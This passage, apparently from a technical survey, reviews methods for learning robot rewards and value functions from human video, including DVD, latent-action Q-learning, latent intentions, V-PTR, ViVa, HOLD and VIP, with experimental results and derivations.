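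DVD only scores clips, so the robot chooses its movements by planning. A separate network predicts the clip that each of many action sequences would produce, and DVD compares these predictions with the person's clip. The planner then samples more sequences near the best, and the robot carries out the one that scores highest. Chen and colleagues trained the prediction network on data that the robot had collected by itself in the test scene, so their experiments on new scenes test whether the reward transfers, not whether the predictions would.

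### How much the human clips added

When Chen and colleagues changed the colours, camera angle and layout of the simulated scene, DVD trained on robot and human clips succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than DVD trained on robot clips alone. They also tested DVD on three tasks absent from its training clips, each specified by a video of a person. For this test, the robot training clips showed the arm opening a drawer, moving something from right to left, and leaving everything in place. The table gives the percentage of successful trials, averaged over three sets of 100.

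| Movements or training clips | Close drawer | Turn tap right | Push cup away | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 20 | 9 | 32 | 20.4 |
| Robot only | 67 | 1 | 30 | 32.7 |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 66 | 19 | 40 | 41.9 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 59 | 17 | 56 | 44.1 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 58 | 53 | 55 | 55.1 |
| Robot and 12 human tasks | 32 | 49 | 57 | 46.0 |

The model trained on robot clips alone closed the drawer two times in three but almost never turned the tap. Chen and colleagues suspect that it sent the arm to the same place, which happened to be near the drawer, whatever the person in the video did. Training on human clips seems to have made DVD use the demonstration, which helped most with the tap. But the success rate for the drawer fell as they added tasks. With twelve tasks, DVD closed the drawer less than half as often as the model trained on robot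 clips alone.

More human data therefore did not always help, and the experiment does not show how to choose the amount in advance. A policy trained to copy the robot's recorded actions and given a demonstration of the task averaged 15.4 per cent, worse than random movement. It had learned to ignore the demonstration and repeat one movement.

The three target tasks were also new to only one part of the system, the network that compares the clips. The encoder had trained on all of Something-Something, which includes those actions, so the results don't show that a robot can judge an action that no part of its system was trained on.

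Chen and colleagues then tested a physical arm, using 80 robot clips for each of two tasks. The clips came from a scene with a filing cabinet, and the test took place in front of a toy kitchen. With six human tasks in training, the arm closed the kitchen door in 13 of 20 attempts and pushed a tissue box to the left in 14 of 20. Its training clips included the first type of task but not the second. With robot clips alone and a person's demonstration, it succeeded 5 times at the first task and 6 at the second. With nine human tasks, it succeeded 9 and 11 times, and with twelve, 10 and 9 times. A difference of four successes in 20 attempts could easily be luck, so these results don't establish that six is the best number of human tasks. The advantage of eight successes over robot clips alone is harder to attribute to chance.

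### What the robot clips repaired

Concept2Robot's classifier was trained only on videos of people. When Chen and colleagues used it as the reward for closing the toy kitchen door, the robot succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 for random movement. In the simulated scenes, DVD with six human tasks beat it by more than 20 points on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that a reward meant to bridge the human-robot gap needs at least a little robot data. They found that 20 robot clips per task worked nearly as well as 120.

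DVD's reward worked in a new kitchen only when it was trained on both human and robot clips. With DVD trained on robot clips alone, the robot closed the kitchen door in 5 of 20 attempts, no better than random, even when the demonstration showed a robot. A plausible reason both were needed is that the robot clips showed what a gripper looks like doing a task, while the human clips showed how varied scenes can be.

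The comparison with Concept2Robot also changes several things at once. Concept2Robot's classifier scores how well a clip matches a label, while DVD compares the clip with a demonstration. Chen and colleagues replaced Concept2Robot's method of generating movements with their own planner, and expected this not to affect which reward did better. They may be right, but the classifier had produced success rates of around 90 per cent on pushing and pulling in its own simulation, where it scored finished videos and each policy had 100,000 attempts to learn from. In the toy kitchen it had to score predicted images, and small errors in those images might matter more for a network trained without robot videos.

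Later work also mixed human and robot video. *Adapt2Reward* (2024) starts from a video-language model and trains it on Something-Something plus 560 robot clips for each task. Some of those clips show failures, which DVD's training lacked. Every mismatched clip in DVD's training shows a different task being completed, so DVD can meet its training objective by telling tasks apart, such as closing and pouring. That objective doesn't train it to give a lower score to a robot that reaches for the right drawer but leaves it open.

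### Motion, outcome and timing

A classifier can also label actions correctly without using the order of the frames, which a reward for closing a drawer needs. Clips of a drawer opening and closing contain much the same pictures, so a network that sees them in random order can't tell which happened. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, trained a small network on Something-Something with ordered frames and again with shuffled ones. It labelled 25.9 per cent of new clips correctly with ordered frames and 22.2 per cent with shuffled ones, while random guessing among 174 labels would get about 0.6 per cent. Most of the network's accuracy therefore remained without frame order, though each figure comes from one short training run and a stronger network would probably gain more from order.

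Some datasets allow such shortcuts more than others. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which presents a large video network trained without labels, classes Something-Something as a test of motion, which requires several frames. It classes Kinetics as a test of appearance, because a single frame is usually enough to identify the action. A reward trained on Kinetics labels would be more likely to respond to the room or the objects in it than one trained on Something-Something.

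The labels omit many details that a person would care about. "Pushing something from left to right" applies whether the cup stops on its coaster or 20 centimetres past it. Chen and colleagues tested DVD only on coarse tasks like these and list finer manipulation as future work. Concept2Robot's classifier cannot score a task outside the 174 labels. HOLD, the method in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (2022), avoids this limit by training on the same videos without using the labels in its reward objective, although one of its two networks began with weights trained to predict them.

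The score also comes only after the run is over. Scoring shorter stretches of video would give earlier feedback, but the network learned from complete actions and wasn't trained to give a half-closed drawer about half the score of a closed one. The planner in DVD partly avoids the wait by scoring predictions before the arm moves, but at least one sampled plan still has to look enough like the finished task to score clearly higher than the others.

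### Success detection and action labels in 2025 and 2026

Success detectors now usually take an instruction in ordinary language instead of choosing from a fixed list, but they still confuse attempting a task with completing it. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), a robot is told to pull out a drawer. The arm misses the handle and the drawer stays shut, yet Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, gives the run 5 out of 5. In another run, the drawer opens and the score is 2. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, with three quarters of the failures arising naturally. The models consistently leaned towards predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous.

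Their results also complicate the lesson from DVD. Models with extra training on robot failures did worse than the versions they had started from, and worse than all but the smallest general-purpose models. Robot clips helped in 2021 because the network had otherwise learned mostly from short clips of hands. Models in 2026 start with much broader training, and specialising them on a few robots may hurt them more than it helps.

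Specialised training can still work well when the test episodes resemble the training data. In *RoboJev*, Josef Chen (2026) trained a detector on about 52,600 recorded episodes and got 95.2 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. The test used 268 new episodes, all from one model of robot arm, so it gives little evidence of how the detector would perform on the variety of robots in FailBench.

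Action labels are now used mostly for pretraining and evaluation rather than as rewards. *V-JEPA 2* uses them for evaluation, training a small classifier on top of the frozen video network to test how much its embeddings reveal about motion. Zhang, Li and colleagues use them for pretraining. Their network first learns to name the actions in Something-Something, then learns from robot demonstrations to describe the state of a task, and passes the description to an existing robot model that chooses the movements. On the easier setting of RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, the combined system succeeded 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent with shuffled human clips and 92.8 per cent without any human clips. The robot model alone reached 92.9 per cent, so the human videos seem to account for the whole gain of about one percentage point.

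## Value functions through latent actions and latent intentions, from 2020

Each clip in Something-Something shows one named action. Most video on the internet has no such label, and the people in it often wander. For example, an estate agent filming a house tour visits every room without trying to reach any of them quickly. From 2020, researchers tried to learn from this kind of footage how close each scene is to a goal by the most direct route, even when the person filming took a longer one.

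In reinforcement learning terms, they wanted to estimate the best achievable value of each scene, which can be much higher than the value of what the person did. Edwards and Isbell's 2019 method counts the steps left in a clip, which treats the two values as equal because it assumes that the person finished as fast as possible.

### A detour in a house tour

Suppose a tour goes from the hall to the kitchen, on to the dining room, back to the hall and into the bathroom. A robot has to find the bathroom, and each step of delay multiplies the value by γ = 0.9.

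| Frame | Room | Steps left in the video | Value from counting | Fewest steps the video shows | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hall | 4 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | kitchen | 3 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 3 | dining room | 2 | 0.81 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 4 | hall | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5 | bathroom | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Counting gives the hall two different values, and a network that minimises squared error would predict their average, 0.78. This is lower than the dining room's 0.81, so a robot rewarded for rising value would lose reward by stepping from the dining room into the hall, even though that is the right way to go.

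Q-learning avoids this by estimating the value of each action in each state and using the highest estimate as the state's value. In the hall, walking to the bathroom has a higher value than walking to the kitchen, so the hall is worth 0.9 however many people turn towards the kitchen. Q-learning can also combine parts of different videos. If another tour shows someone walking from the kitchen straight back to the hall, the kitchen's value rises from 0.73 to 0.81, even if that tour never reaches a bathroom. But Q-learning needs to know which action led to each new frame, and video doesn't record that.

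### Guessing the actions from the pictures

Chang, Gupta and Gupta (2020), in *Semantic Visual Navigation by Watching YouTube Videos*, used other models to fill in the missing actions and rewards. They collected 1,387 house tours totaling 119 hours. They sampled one frame every 1.5 seconds and removed outdoor scenes and people, which left about 550,000 pairs of consecutive frames.

To label the actions, they trained an inverse model, a network that predicts a move from the images before and after it. The training data came from a simulated robot that took 40,000 random steps in 15 scanned houses, going forward 25 centimetres or turning 30 degrees left or right. The network identified about 96 per cent of the moves correctly on new images from the robot. It then labelled each pair of YouTube frames with the robot move that would have changed the view most similarly. A person usually walks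 further than 25 centimetres in the 1.5 seconds between frames, so the labels are more informative about direction than distance.

For the rewards, they used an existing object detector and five kinds of object: beds, chairs, couches, dining tables and toilets. The frames in which the detector was most confident of finding an object, the top 10 per cent, got a reward of 1 for that object, and all others got 0. Q-learning then moved its estimate for each image *I* and action *a* towards

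*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ max Q(*I*ₜ₊₁, *a′*)

where the maximum is over the next action *a′*. The value of an image is its largest Q, which falls by a factor of γ for each step between the camera and the nearest view of the object.

The researchers chose the goals, and the tours showed how buildings are laid out. The procedure does not estimate what the person filming wanted. Chang and colleagues give the example of restaurants, where the toilets tend to be at the back and around a corner, so an image of such a corner should have a high value even with no toilet in sight.

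They tested the values on a simulated robot that looks in 12 directions whenever it stops. It scores each view and heads for the highest-scoring one, using a depth camera and a conventional planner to get there. The score combines the learned value with the detector's confidence and a preference for nearby places. They ran 1,075 searches in five new houses, and each search ended automatically when the robot came within a metre of the object. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the robot's route, with failures counted as zero. Its average is usually called SPL (success weighted by path length).

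| Method | SPL | Objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic exploration | 0.30 | 67% |
| Exploration with the object detector | 0.46 | 75% |
| Exploration with the detector and video values | 0.53 | 79% |
| Exploration with values from labelled maps | 0.55 | 81% |
| Copying the guessed actions | 0.25 | 53% |
| Most efficient policy from reinforcement learning alone | 0.29 | 56% |

The detector-guided robot is the fairer baseline for judging what the videos contributed, because it was the same except for the learned values. The reinforcement learning policies had neither the map nor the planner, so the large gap to them is a poor measure. Adding the learned values to the detector-guided robot raised SPL from 0.46 to 0.53. Most of the gain came from searches that started more than 3 metres from the object. SPL rose from 0.53 to 0.63 at 3 to 5 metres and from 0.22 to 0.30 at 5 to 15 metres,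 but only from 0.73 to 0.75 within 3 metres. This is consistent with the values encoding where objects tend to be, since a detector is enough once the object is in view. The advantage was smaller when the robot had to judge for itself when it had arrived, with an SPL of 0.22 with the learned values and 0.19 without them.

Chang and colleagues also built a test in which the videos rarely showed the best route. Half of the videos showed a roundabout path to a nearby goal, 49.5 per cent showed a path to a goal further away, and 0.5 per cent showed the direct path to the nearby goal. Values learned without actions sent the robot to the far goal, while Q-learning with guessed actions consistently sent it to the near one.

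Errors in the guessed actions seem to have mattered little. In a separate test with synthetic tours, true actions gave an SPL of 0.41 and guessed ones 0.40. But those tours came from the simulator, so the test doesn't show how well the labels work on videos filmed by people. Walking with a camera is also an unusually favourable case, since a person and a wheeled robot change the view in similar ways. Folding a shirt, for example, involves movements that don't correspond to any of the robot's three moves.

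### Letting a network invent the actions

The same three researchers later removed the need for the inverse model. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (Chang, Gupta and Gupta, 2022) presents Latent Action Q-learning, in which a network learns a small set of action labels, called latent actions, and assigns one to each pair of frames.

The network *f* predicts the next frame from the current frame *o*ₜ and a label *â*. For each pair of frames, the method tries every label and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. It then trains the network to reduce that error:

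L = min ‖*f*(*o*ₜ, *â*) − *o*ₜ₊₁‖²

In the hall, one label can't predict both the kitchen and the bathroom, so the network predicts more accurately by using a different label for each. Repeating the two steps sorts the transitions into groups, which Q-learning then treats as actions.

Chang and colleagues prove that the resulting values are correct if the invented actions are a refinement of the real ones, meaning that in every state, each invented action has the same effect as some real action and each real action has at least one invented equivalent. Splitting "turn left" into four duplicate labels doesn't change the values, because the best of four equal options is worth the same as any one of them. A label's meaning can also vary between states, so label 3 can lead to the kitchen from the hall and to the window from the bedroom.

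A label that covers two different actions in the same state is a problem because its value is an average of both. If every action has the same label, Q-learning finds the value of what the filmed person did, including any detours.

A test on a 6 × 6 grid shows the difference. The goal is in one corner, and a simulated walker moves away from it nine times in ten. Q-learning on 20,000 of these walks recovered the optimal values with the true actions and also when each action had four random duplicates. It failed when all actions shared a single label and when half the labels were replaced by random ones.

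The main experiments covered five simulated environments. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with values learned from the true actions. The last column compares two runs that both used true actions, so it gives a rough upper limit for the scores.

| Environment | One label | Latent actions | True actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Freeway, an Atari game | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
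| Navigation in a scanned building | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Point moving through a maze | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Learning from true actions was unstable in the kitchen, so the researchers wrote the reference values by hand. Latent actions helped least in Freeway and the kitchen, where ignoring actions already gave a good ordering. In Freeway, the recorded player mostly moved toward the goal, so the value of its behavior was close to the best value.

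In the navigation test with the near and far goals, SPL was 0.53 with one label, 0.82 with latent actions and 0.95 with the inverse model from 2020. Latent actions therefore closed about two thirds of the gap without the 40,000 robot steps that the inverse model needs.

The values also helped agents with different bodies. Values learned from a point moving through a maze sped up learning for a simulated four-legged ant, and values from a robot arm did the same for a floating hook in the kitchen. However, none of the five environments used video of people, and the data included the reward for every step. Latent Action Q-learning can learn an efficient way to reach a goal even if the recordings don't show one, but a person still has to specify the goal.

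### Telling choice from luck

Suppose a video shows someone tossing bottle caps at a bin across the room, and one in ten goes in. Latent Action Q-learning would probably label "lands in the bin" and "lands on the floor" as different actions, because a single prediction can't match both outcomes. Q-learning would then use the value of the better action, so it would value standing across the room from the bin as if every toss went in.

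The footage alone isn't enough to correct this error. Someone with perfect aim who chose to miss nine times in ten would produce the same footage, and for that person the high value would be right. Chang and colleagues prove the general point with two tiny worlds that allow the same transitions. In one, a particular action always leads from the start to the goal, while in the other it does so one time in ten. With a discount factor of 0.9, the start is worth 1 in the first world and 0.91 in the second. A method that uses only the transitions must assign the start the same value in both worlds, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

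How much this matters depends on whether luck affects all the options or only some. Chang and colleagues made their grid sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The learned values became too high, but by a similar amount everywhere, so following them still led in the right direction. With the bottle caps, only the value of tossing would be too high, and tossing would look better than walking over to the bin because it takes fewer steps.

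### Replacing actions with intentions

Latent Action Q-learning finds values for one reward at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine, 2023) presents a method that learns about many possible goals at once, from data with neither actions nor rewards. The method estimates what would happen if the person were pursuing a different goal, rather than if they took a different action, as Q-learning does.

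They call each such goal an intention, *z*. It stands for a reward function *r*_z, and a person with intention *z* acts optimally for that reward. The intention-conditioned value function is the expected discounted number of visits to an outcome *s*₊ by such a person, starting from state *s*:

V(*s*, *s*₊, *z*) = E_z[Σ γᵗ 1(*sₜ* = *s*₊)]

The term 1(*sₜ* = *s*₊) is 1 if the person is at the outcome at step *t* and 0 otherwise. In the house, take γ = 0.9 and suppose people stay at their destination once they reach it. Someone in the hall who intends to reach the bathroom gets there after one step, so the discounted visits to the bathroom add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and those to the kitchen add up to 0. If the person instead intends to reach the dining room through the kitchen, the totals are 0.9 for the kitchen and 8.1 for the dining room.

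Multiplying each state's reward by its visit count and adding the results gives the value under any reward function, including one chosen later. If each step in the dining room has a reward of 1 and each step in a freshly mopped kitchen has a reward of −2, walking from the hall to the dining room has a value of 8.1 − 1.8 = 6.3.

With a small number of states, the visits are the entries of the matrix (I − γP_z)⁻¹, where P_z holds the probabilities of moving between states under intention *z*. The same expression appears in Ng and Russell's theorem on inverse reinforcement learning. To look up one entry, we pick a row for the starting state and a column for the outcome. Video has far too many possible images for such a table, so Ghosh and colleagues replace each part with a learned approximation:

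V(*s*, *s*₊, *z*) ≈ φ(*s*)ᵀ T(*z*) ψ(*s*₊)

Here φ(*s*) is an embedding of the current state, ψ(*s*₊) is an embedding of the outcome, and T(*z*) is a matrix that depends on the intention. Adding up the outcomes, weighted by a reward *r*, gives

V_r(*s*) ≈ φ(*s*)ᵀ [T(*z*) Σ *r*(*s*₊)ψ(*s*₊)]

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the current state. A robot given a new task could therefore keep φ and learn only one list of weights, which is much less to learn than a value function from scratch. Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the total squared error of the approximation is at most ε, some choice of weights has a total squared error of at most ε Σ *r*(*s*₊)².

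### Whether a step served an intention

To learn these values, the method has to know where a person with intention *z* would go next, but the film shows only where the actual person went. So for each filmed step from *s* to *s′*, it computes an advantage:

A = *r*_z(*s*) + γV(*s′*, *z*, *z*) − V(*s*, *z*, *z*)

V(*s*, *z*, *z*) is the current estimate of how well someone in state *s* will do at *z* while pursuing it. A negative advantage means that the step left the person worse off for that purpose than the estimate had predicted. Training then minimises

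|α − 1(A < 0)| × (V(*s*, *s*₊, *z*) − 1(*s* = *s*₊) − γV(*s′*, *s*₊, *z*))²

The squared part compares the estimate for the current state with the estimate one step later. The factor in front weights the step by α if the advantage is zero or positive, and by 1 − α if it is negative. Statisticians call the result an expectile. With α = 0.5, all steps count equally, which gives the value of the filmed behaviour. As α approaches 1, only the steps that suit the intention count, and the estimate approaches the best achievable value.

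The same filmed step trains the value estimates for different goals, but with different weights. Suppose α = 0.9 and a video shows a step from the hall to the kitchen, in a house where one can also walk back. If the goal is the bathroom, the hall is worth 9 and the kitchen 8.1, so the advantage is 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 and the step gets a weight of 0.1. If the goal is the dining room, the hall is worth 8.1 and the kitchen 9, so the advantage is 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 and the weight is 0.9.

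Luck can bias this test, as it can latent actions, because a step in which the cap lands in the bin by chance looks like a good one for anyone who wanted it there. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this bias and report that it was not a major problem in their experiments.

### What "intention" means here

In the experiments, each intention is the goal of reaching a particular frame from the dataset. Training selects these frames partly at random, regardless of what the filmed person was doing. An intention is therefore a hypothetical about what would happen from the current frame if someone were trying to reach the selected one.

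With an intention-conditioned value function, the user supplies the goal later, so the method doesn't estimate which intention the person had or depend on whether behaviour can identify it. A step into the kitchen can have a high advantage for fetching a cup, opening the fridge and leaving by the back door. Baker and colleagues' inverse planning would give each of these goals a probability based on the person's movements. The intention-conditioned value function has no such probabilities and doesn't represent what the person believes or which goals they prefer.

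Modelling many intentions seems to help an agent plan. Ghosh and colleagues first trained on a million frames of a simulated ant walking through mazes, then gave a learner 250,000 steps with actions and rewards. The first stage raised success from 45 per cent to 66 and 75 per cent on two datasets from a medium-sized maze, and from 18 and 26 per cent to 32 and 35 per cent on two from a large maze. When they modelled only the behaviour in the data, performance fell in the large maze but not in the medium one. They suggest that hypothetical goals matter more when the route is long.

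In X-MAGICAL, the block-sweeping simulation from XIRL, the intention method was the only one tested whose features let the gripper perform well after training on videos of the other bodies. Reinforcement Learning with Videos, which uses an inverse model to label footage with guessed robot actions, did reasonably well with videos of the same body but failed completely with the others. This suggests that guessing the robot's actions hurts performance when the filmed body moves differently from the robot.

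The study's only internet footage was about 90 minutes of YouTube video for each of four Atari games, including a recording made by pointing a phone at a screen. The features greatly improved a later learner's results in three of the games.

### Adding video of people to a robot arm

Bhateja, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Offline RL from Internet Videos via Value-Function Pre-Training*, applied the method to Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of everyday activities. Their system, V-PTR, trains in three phases:

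1. It learns an intention-conditioned value function from about 4 million pairs of Ego4D frames.
2. It keeps the image encoder and trains it further on 150,000 recorded robot steps in toy kitchens, with actions and rewards. This phase uses conservative Q-learning, which holds down the estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain.
3. It continues the same training with 10 demonstrations of the target task, collected by remote control in a new toy kitchen.

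The table shows how many attempts succeeded on a real WidowX arm. The first two columns cover four pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a knife in a pot.

| Training | Varied positions (48 attempts) | New distracting objects (48) | New target objects (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-PTR | 24 | 20 | 3 |
| Without human video | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the second phase | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| VIP on the same video | 2 | 4 | 3 |

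Removing the human video cut the successes from 24 to 5, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. Removing the robot data from the second phase reduced successes by almost as much. The evidence on new target objects is weak because the table has only nine attempts per method. The paper's text gives a success rate of one half, but the table shows 3 out of 9.

How much human video helps also depends on how the robot receives its task. In the main test, each task had an arbitrary code, and V-PTR had 19 more successes than the version without human video. When Bhateja and colleagues used written instructions instead, the gap shrank to 10, with V-PTR succeeding in 27 of 48 attempts at the same four tasks and the version without human video in 17.

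VIP also learns values from video, using a mathematical duality to remove actions from the equations. In the first test, it used the same Ego4D footage and later training as V-PTR but did no better than training without human video. So the footage alone wasn't enough, and how V-PTR learned from it probably mattered. The two did about equally well at sweeping beans, where V-PTR succeeded 6 times out of 12 and VIP succeeded 5 times out of 12.

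V-PTR keeps only the encoder from its training on human video and does not use the learned values to score the robot. The video therefore influences what the robot's networks respond to in an image. Consistent with this, an analysis of which parts of the image affected the policy found that V-PTR's policy depended mostly on the object and the gripper, while the policies from VIP and from training without video depended more on the background. All the methods remained sensitive to changes in camera angle and the height of the work surface.

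### Using the values to guide learning

Dashora, Ghosh and Levine (2025), in *ViVa*, use the learned values as part of the reward while a robot practises. The user supplies a goal image *g*, and the robot receives

*r̂*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + V(*s*, *g*)

where *r* is the task's own reward for success. ViVa's value function assigns −1 to every step until the goal, so V is roughly minus the number of steps remaining, with later steps discounted. It uses one network for state, outcome and intention together, because Dashora and colleagues found that this gave better values than the factorised version. V-PTR needed the factorisation to get a reusable encoder, but ViVa needs only the number.

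Adding V itself at every step, instead of the change in V, loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping. Dashora and colleagues found that returns varied more with the potential-based form. They also note that a state wrongly rated as near the goal can attract the robot and keep it from succeeding.

Training starts with about 3,000 hours of Ego4D video and continues on recordings from the robot's own environment. The robot then practises, and each training batch is half new attempts and half earlier recordings. All the tests were in simulation.

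In one test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it in a tray. The earlier robot recordings contained 10,000 grasping attempts, about 40 per cent of them successful, and some work with drawers, but no examples of placing. ViVa learned the task, while a method that practised with the same recordings but without the learned values failed. This shows that the values were useful for a goal absent from those recordings. It doesn't show how much the human video contributed, because ViVa had also trained its values on the robot recordings.

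In a separate experiment, Dashora and colleagues isolated the effect of Ego4D by training the value function with and without it while varying the amount of robot data. With little robot data, Ego4D about doubled performance, and the benefit shrank as the robot data grew. With no robot data, the values from Ego4D gave poor results. In another simulator, where the recordings contained about 1,000 failed attempts to open cabinets, Ego4D tended to speed up learning.

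V-PTR and ViVa are both consistent with Chen and colleagues' 2021 finding with DVD that human video helps a robot most when training also includes footage of the robot. Neither shows that value functions trained only on human video can guide a robot. ViVa tested this directly and got poor results, though the test was in a simulator, which looks less like Ego4D's videos than a real kitchen would.

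### Latent actions since then

ViVa continues the work on value functions in 2025, but uses intentions rather than latent actions. Researchers have mostly used latent actions to train policies, including in 2025 and 2026. Dashora and colleagues describe methods that infer latent actions from video, then use a smaller set of robot recordings to translate them into real commands. Wang and colleagues' 2026 review still includes latent actions.

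A policy can be trained to copy latent actions without a reward or a goal image, which makes it easier to train on large collections of video. But it learns to do what people did, so if it were trained on the house tour, it would go from the hall to the kitchen as often as to the bathroom, unless an instruction or later training directed it to one of them.

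## Temporal distance to a goal image, from 2022

Some researchers used latent actions and latent intentions to find short routes in footage of people who often took long ones. From 2022, others assumed that people on film take roughly the shortest route, and tried to make one score work for many tasks. They trained a model on thousands of unrelated clips to estimate the temporal distance between two images, which is the number of time steps it takes to get from one to the other. A user then gives the robot a goal image, and the robot's reward increases as the estimated distance to that image falls.

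### Counting the frames between two pictures

HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), the method in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, has two versions. HOLD-R learns by regression. It takes a frame *s*ₜ and another frame δ steps later in the same clip, predicts the gap *d*, and trains to reduce the squared error

(*d*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊δ) − δ)²

Any later frame can serve as the goal, so a five-frame clip gives ten training pairs. The predictions are rough, with an average error of about 1.5 seconds on new clips, which last about four seconds.

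HOLD-C learns an embedding with the single-camera training method from time-contrastive networks, which pulls neighbouring frames together and pushes others apart. It uses the distance between two embeddings as *d* instead of predicting time. Both versions were trained on the Something-Something clips, with no robot data.

The robot's reward for reaching scene *s′* when the goal image is *g* is

*r* = −max(0, *d*(*s′*, *g*) − *d*(*g*, *g*))/*T*

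The constant *T* keeps this reward small relative to any reward for success. Subtracting *d*(*g*, *g*) corrects for footage that people recorded after they had finished the task. Clips with this extra footage contain pairs of nearly identical final frames many steps apart, so HOLD-R learns to assign a positive distance between a finished scene and itself. After the subtraction, the reward has a maximum of 0, which it reaches at the goal.

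A robot rarely works at a person's pace, so the number of steps a person takes won't match the number a robot needs. The paper argues that only the ranking has to match. At every moment on the shortest path, a robot is as close to the goal as it could be by then. This stays true for any score that ranks scenes in the same order as the true distance, so the shortest path still collects the most reward. For example, if a robot needs 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 steps from the five drawer positions, a model trained on people could give distances of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, or even 9, 8, 3, 1 and 0, without changing the best policy.

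The argument assumes that each action has a predictable result and that the ranking is right for the robot. Suppose the goal image shows a thin book held in the air. A person lifts the book straight off the table, so a model trained on videos of people will rate a book lying flat as close to the goal. A gripper may first have to slide the book over the table's edge, and it would lose reward for doing so if the model rates the overhanging book as farther from the goal.

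### What the success reward contributed

The HOLD experiments used simulated robot arms that learned from images. In the main tests, each arm received the learned reward, plus an extra 1 whenever the simulator detected success. The baseline was an arm that received only the success reward.

| Task | HOLD-C and success reward | Success reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck to a target | 80,000 steps | 800,000 steps |
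| Opening a drawer | 150,000 steps | Not reached after 2.75 million steps |

The table shows how long each arm took to reach the same total reward. HOLD-C was 10 times faster at pushing and at least 18 times faster at opening the drawer. But for the drawer, HOLD-C had a second goal image, which showed the gripper in the handle. Without it, the arm moved to its position in the final goal image and left the drawer shut. Some of the speedup on the drawer may therefore come from a person having split the task in two.

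The puck task failed in the same way when the researchers removed the success reward. The arm soon moved to its position in the goal image but ignored the puck. In videos of people, the hand moves in a regular way throughout the clip, while the object may sit still for half of it, so the hand's position is an easy guide to how much time has passed. The researchers conclude that HOLD may work better as a guide to exploration than as the whole reward for tasks where the object can start anywhere.

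On three easier tasks, the arm already learned quickly from the success reward alone, which left little room for improvement, but HOLD still sped up learning. With HOLD, the arm learned to close a drawer without any success reward. HOLD also helped with turning a tap to the right, although no training clip combined a tap with the most similar label. Rewarding the arm using a cruder distance, the pixel-by-pixel difference between its camera image and the goal image, also beat the success reward alone at pushing, but it took many more attempts than HOLD.

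Accuracy on human video did not predict which reward would train the robot better. HOLD-R ordered new human frames more accurately than HOLD-C (Spearman correlation of 0.67 against 0.62), but the arm learned the puck-pushing task faster with HOLD-C.

### A value function without the actions

HOLD-R assumes that people's timing is informative and copies it. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) instead derived their method, VIP, from the reinforcement learning problem of finding a policy that would bring a person to the goal, even though nobody recorded the person's actions. The derivation has five steps.

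1. Imagine a policy that chooses human actions, and look for the one that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ *r*(*o*ₜ, *g*)] − KL(policy's visits ‖ visits in the videos)

Here *o*ₜ is the camera image at step *t* and *r* is a reward for reaching goal *g*. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's distribution of scenes and actions differs from the distribution in the videos, and is zero when they match. We can't solve this problem directly because both distributions include actions.

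2. Replace the problem with its dual. The original problem chooses how often to visit each scene, under the constraint that every visit must either begin there or follow from another scene. The dual puts a price on each constraint and searches for the best prices, and these prices turn out to be a value function V:

min (1 − γ)E[V(*o*₀, *g*)] + log E[exp(*r*(*o*, *g*) + γV(*o′*, *g*) − V(*o*, *g*))]

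The minimum is over V, *o*₀ is the first frame of a clip, and *o* and *o′* are consecutive frames. Actions no longer appear because an action matters only through the scene it leads to, and if its result is certain, the next frame of the video shows that scene.

3. Set the reward to −1 for every frame until the goal and 0 at the goal. The value is then minus the discounted number of steps that remain.

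4. Use distance between embeddings in place of a separate value network. If φ computes the embedding, let *D*(*o*) = ‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖ and set V(*o*, *g*) = −*D*(*o*).

5. Choose φ. In the full problem, the embedding maximises the result of step 2 after V has minimised it. Changing the sign turns this into a loss, and an inequality lets the minus sign move inside the exponential:

L = (1 − γ)E[*D*(*o*₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γ*D*(*o′*) − *D*(*o*))]

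These signs follow the derivation and pseudocode in the paper's appendix. In the main text's formula, the two distances in the exponential are swapped.

Step 4 is an approximation. The derivation treats V as already optimal, but once the distance replaces V, no part of the loss optimizes for the best value. Each filmed step pushes the earlier frame further from the goal than the later one, even if the person was taking a detour. In a house tour that ends in the bathroom, the step from the hall to the kitchen would push the hall away from the bathroom. The intention-conditioned value function gives such steps less weight. Ma and colleagues instead rely on people's videos being close to optimal for reaching their final frames.

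### Pulling the ends together

The two parts of the loss work against each other. The first part shortens the distance between a clip's first frame and its goal. The second part grows when a frame is too close to the goal compared with the frame after it, so training moves that frame farther from the goal.

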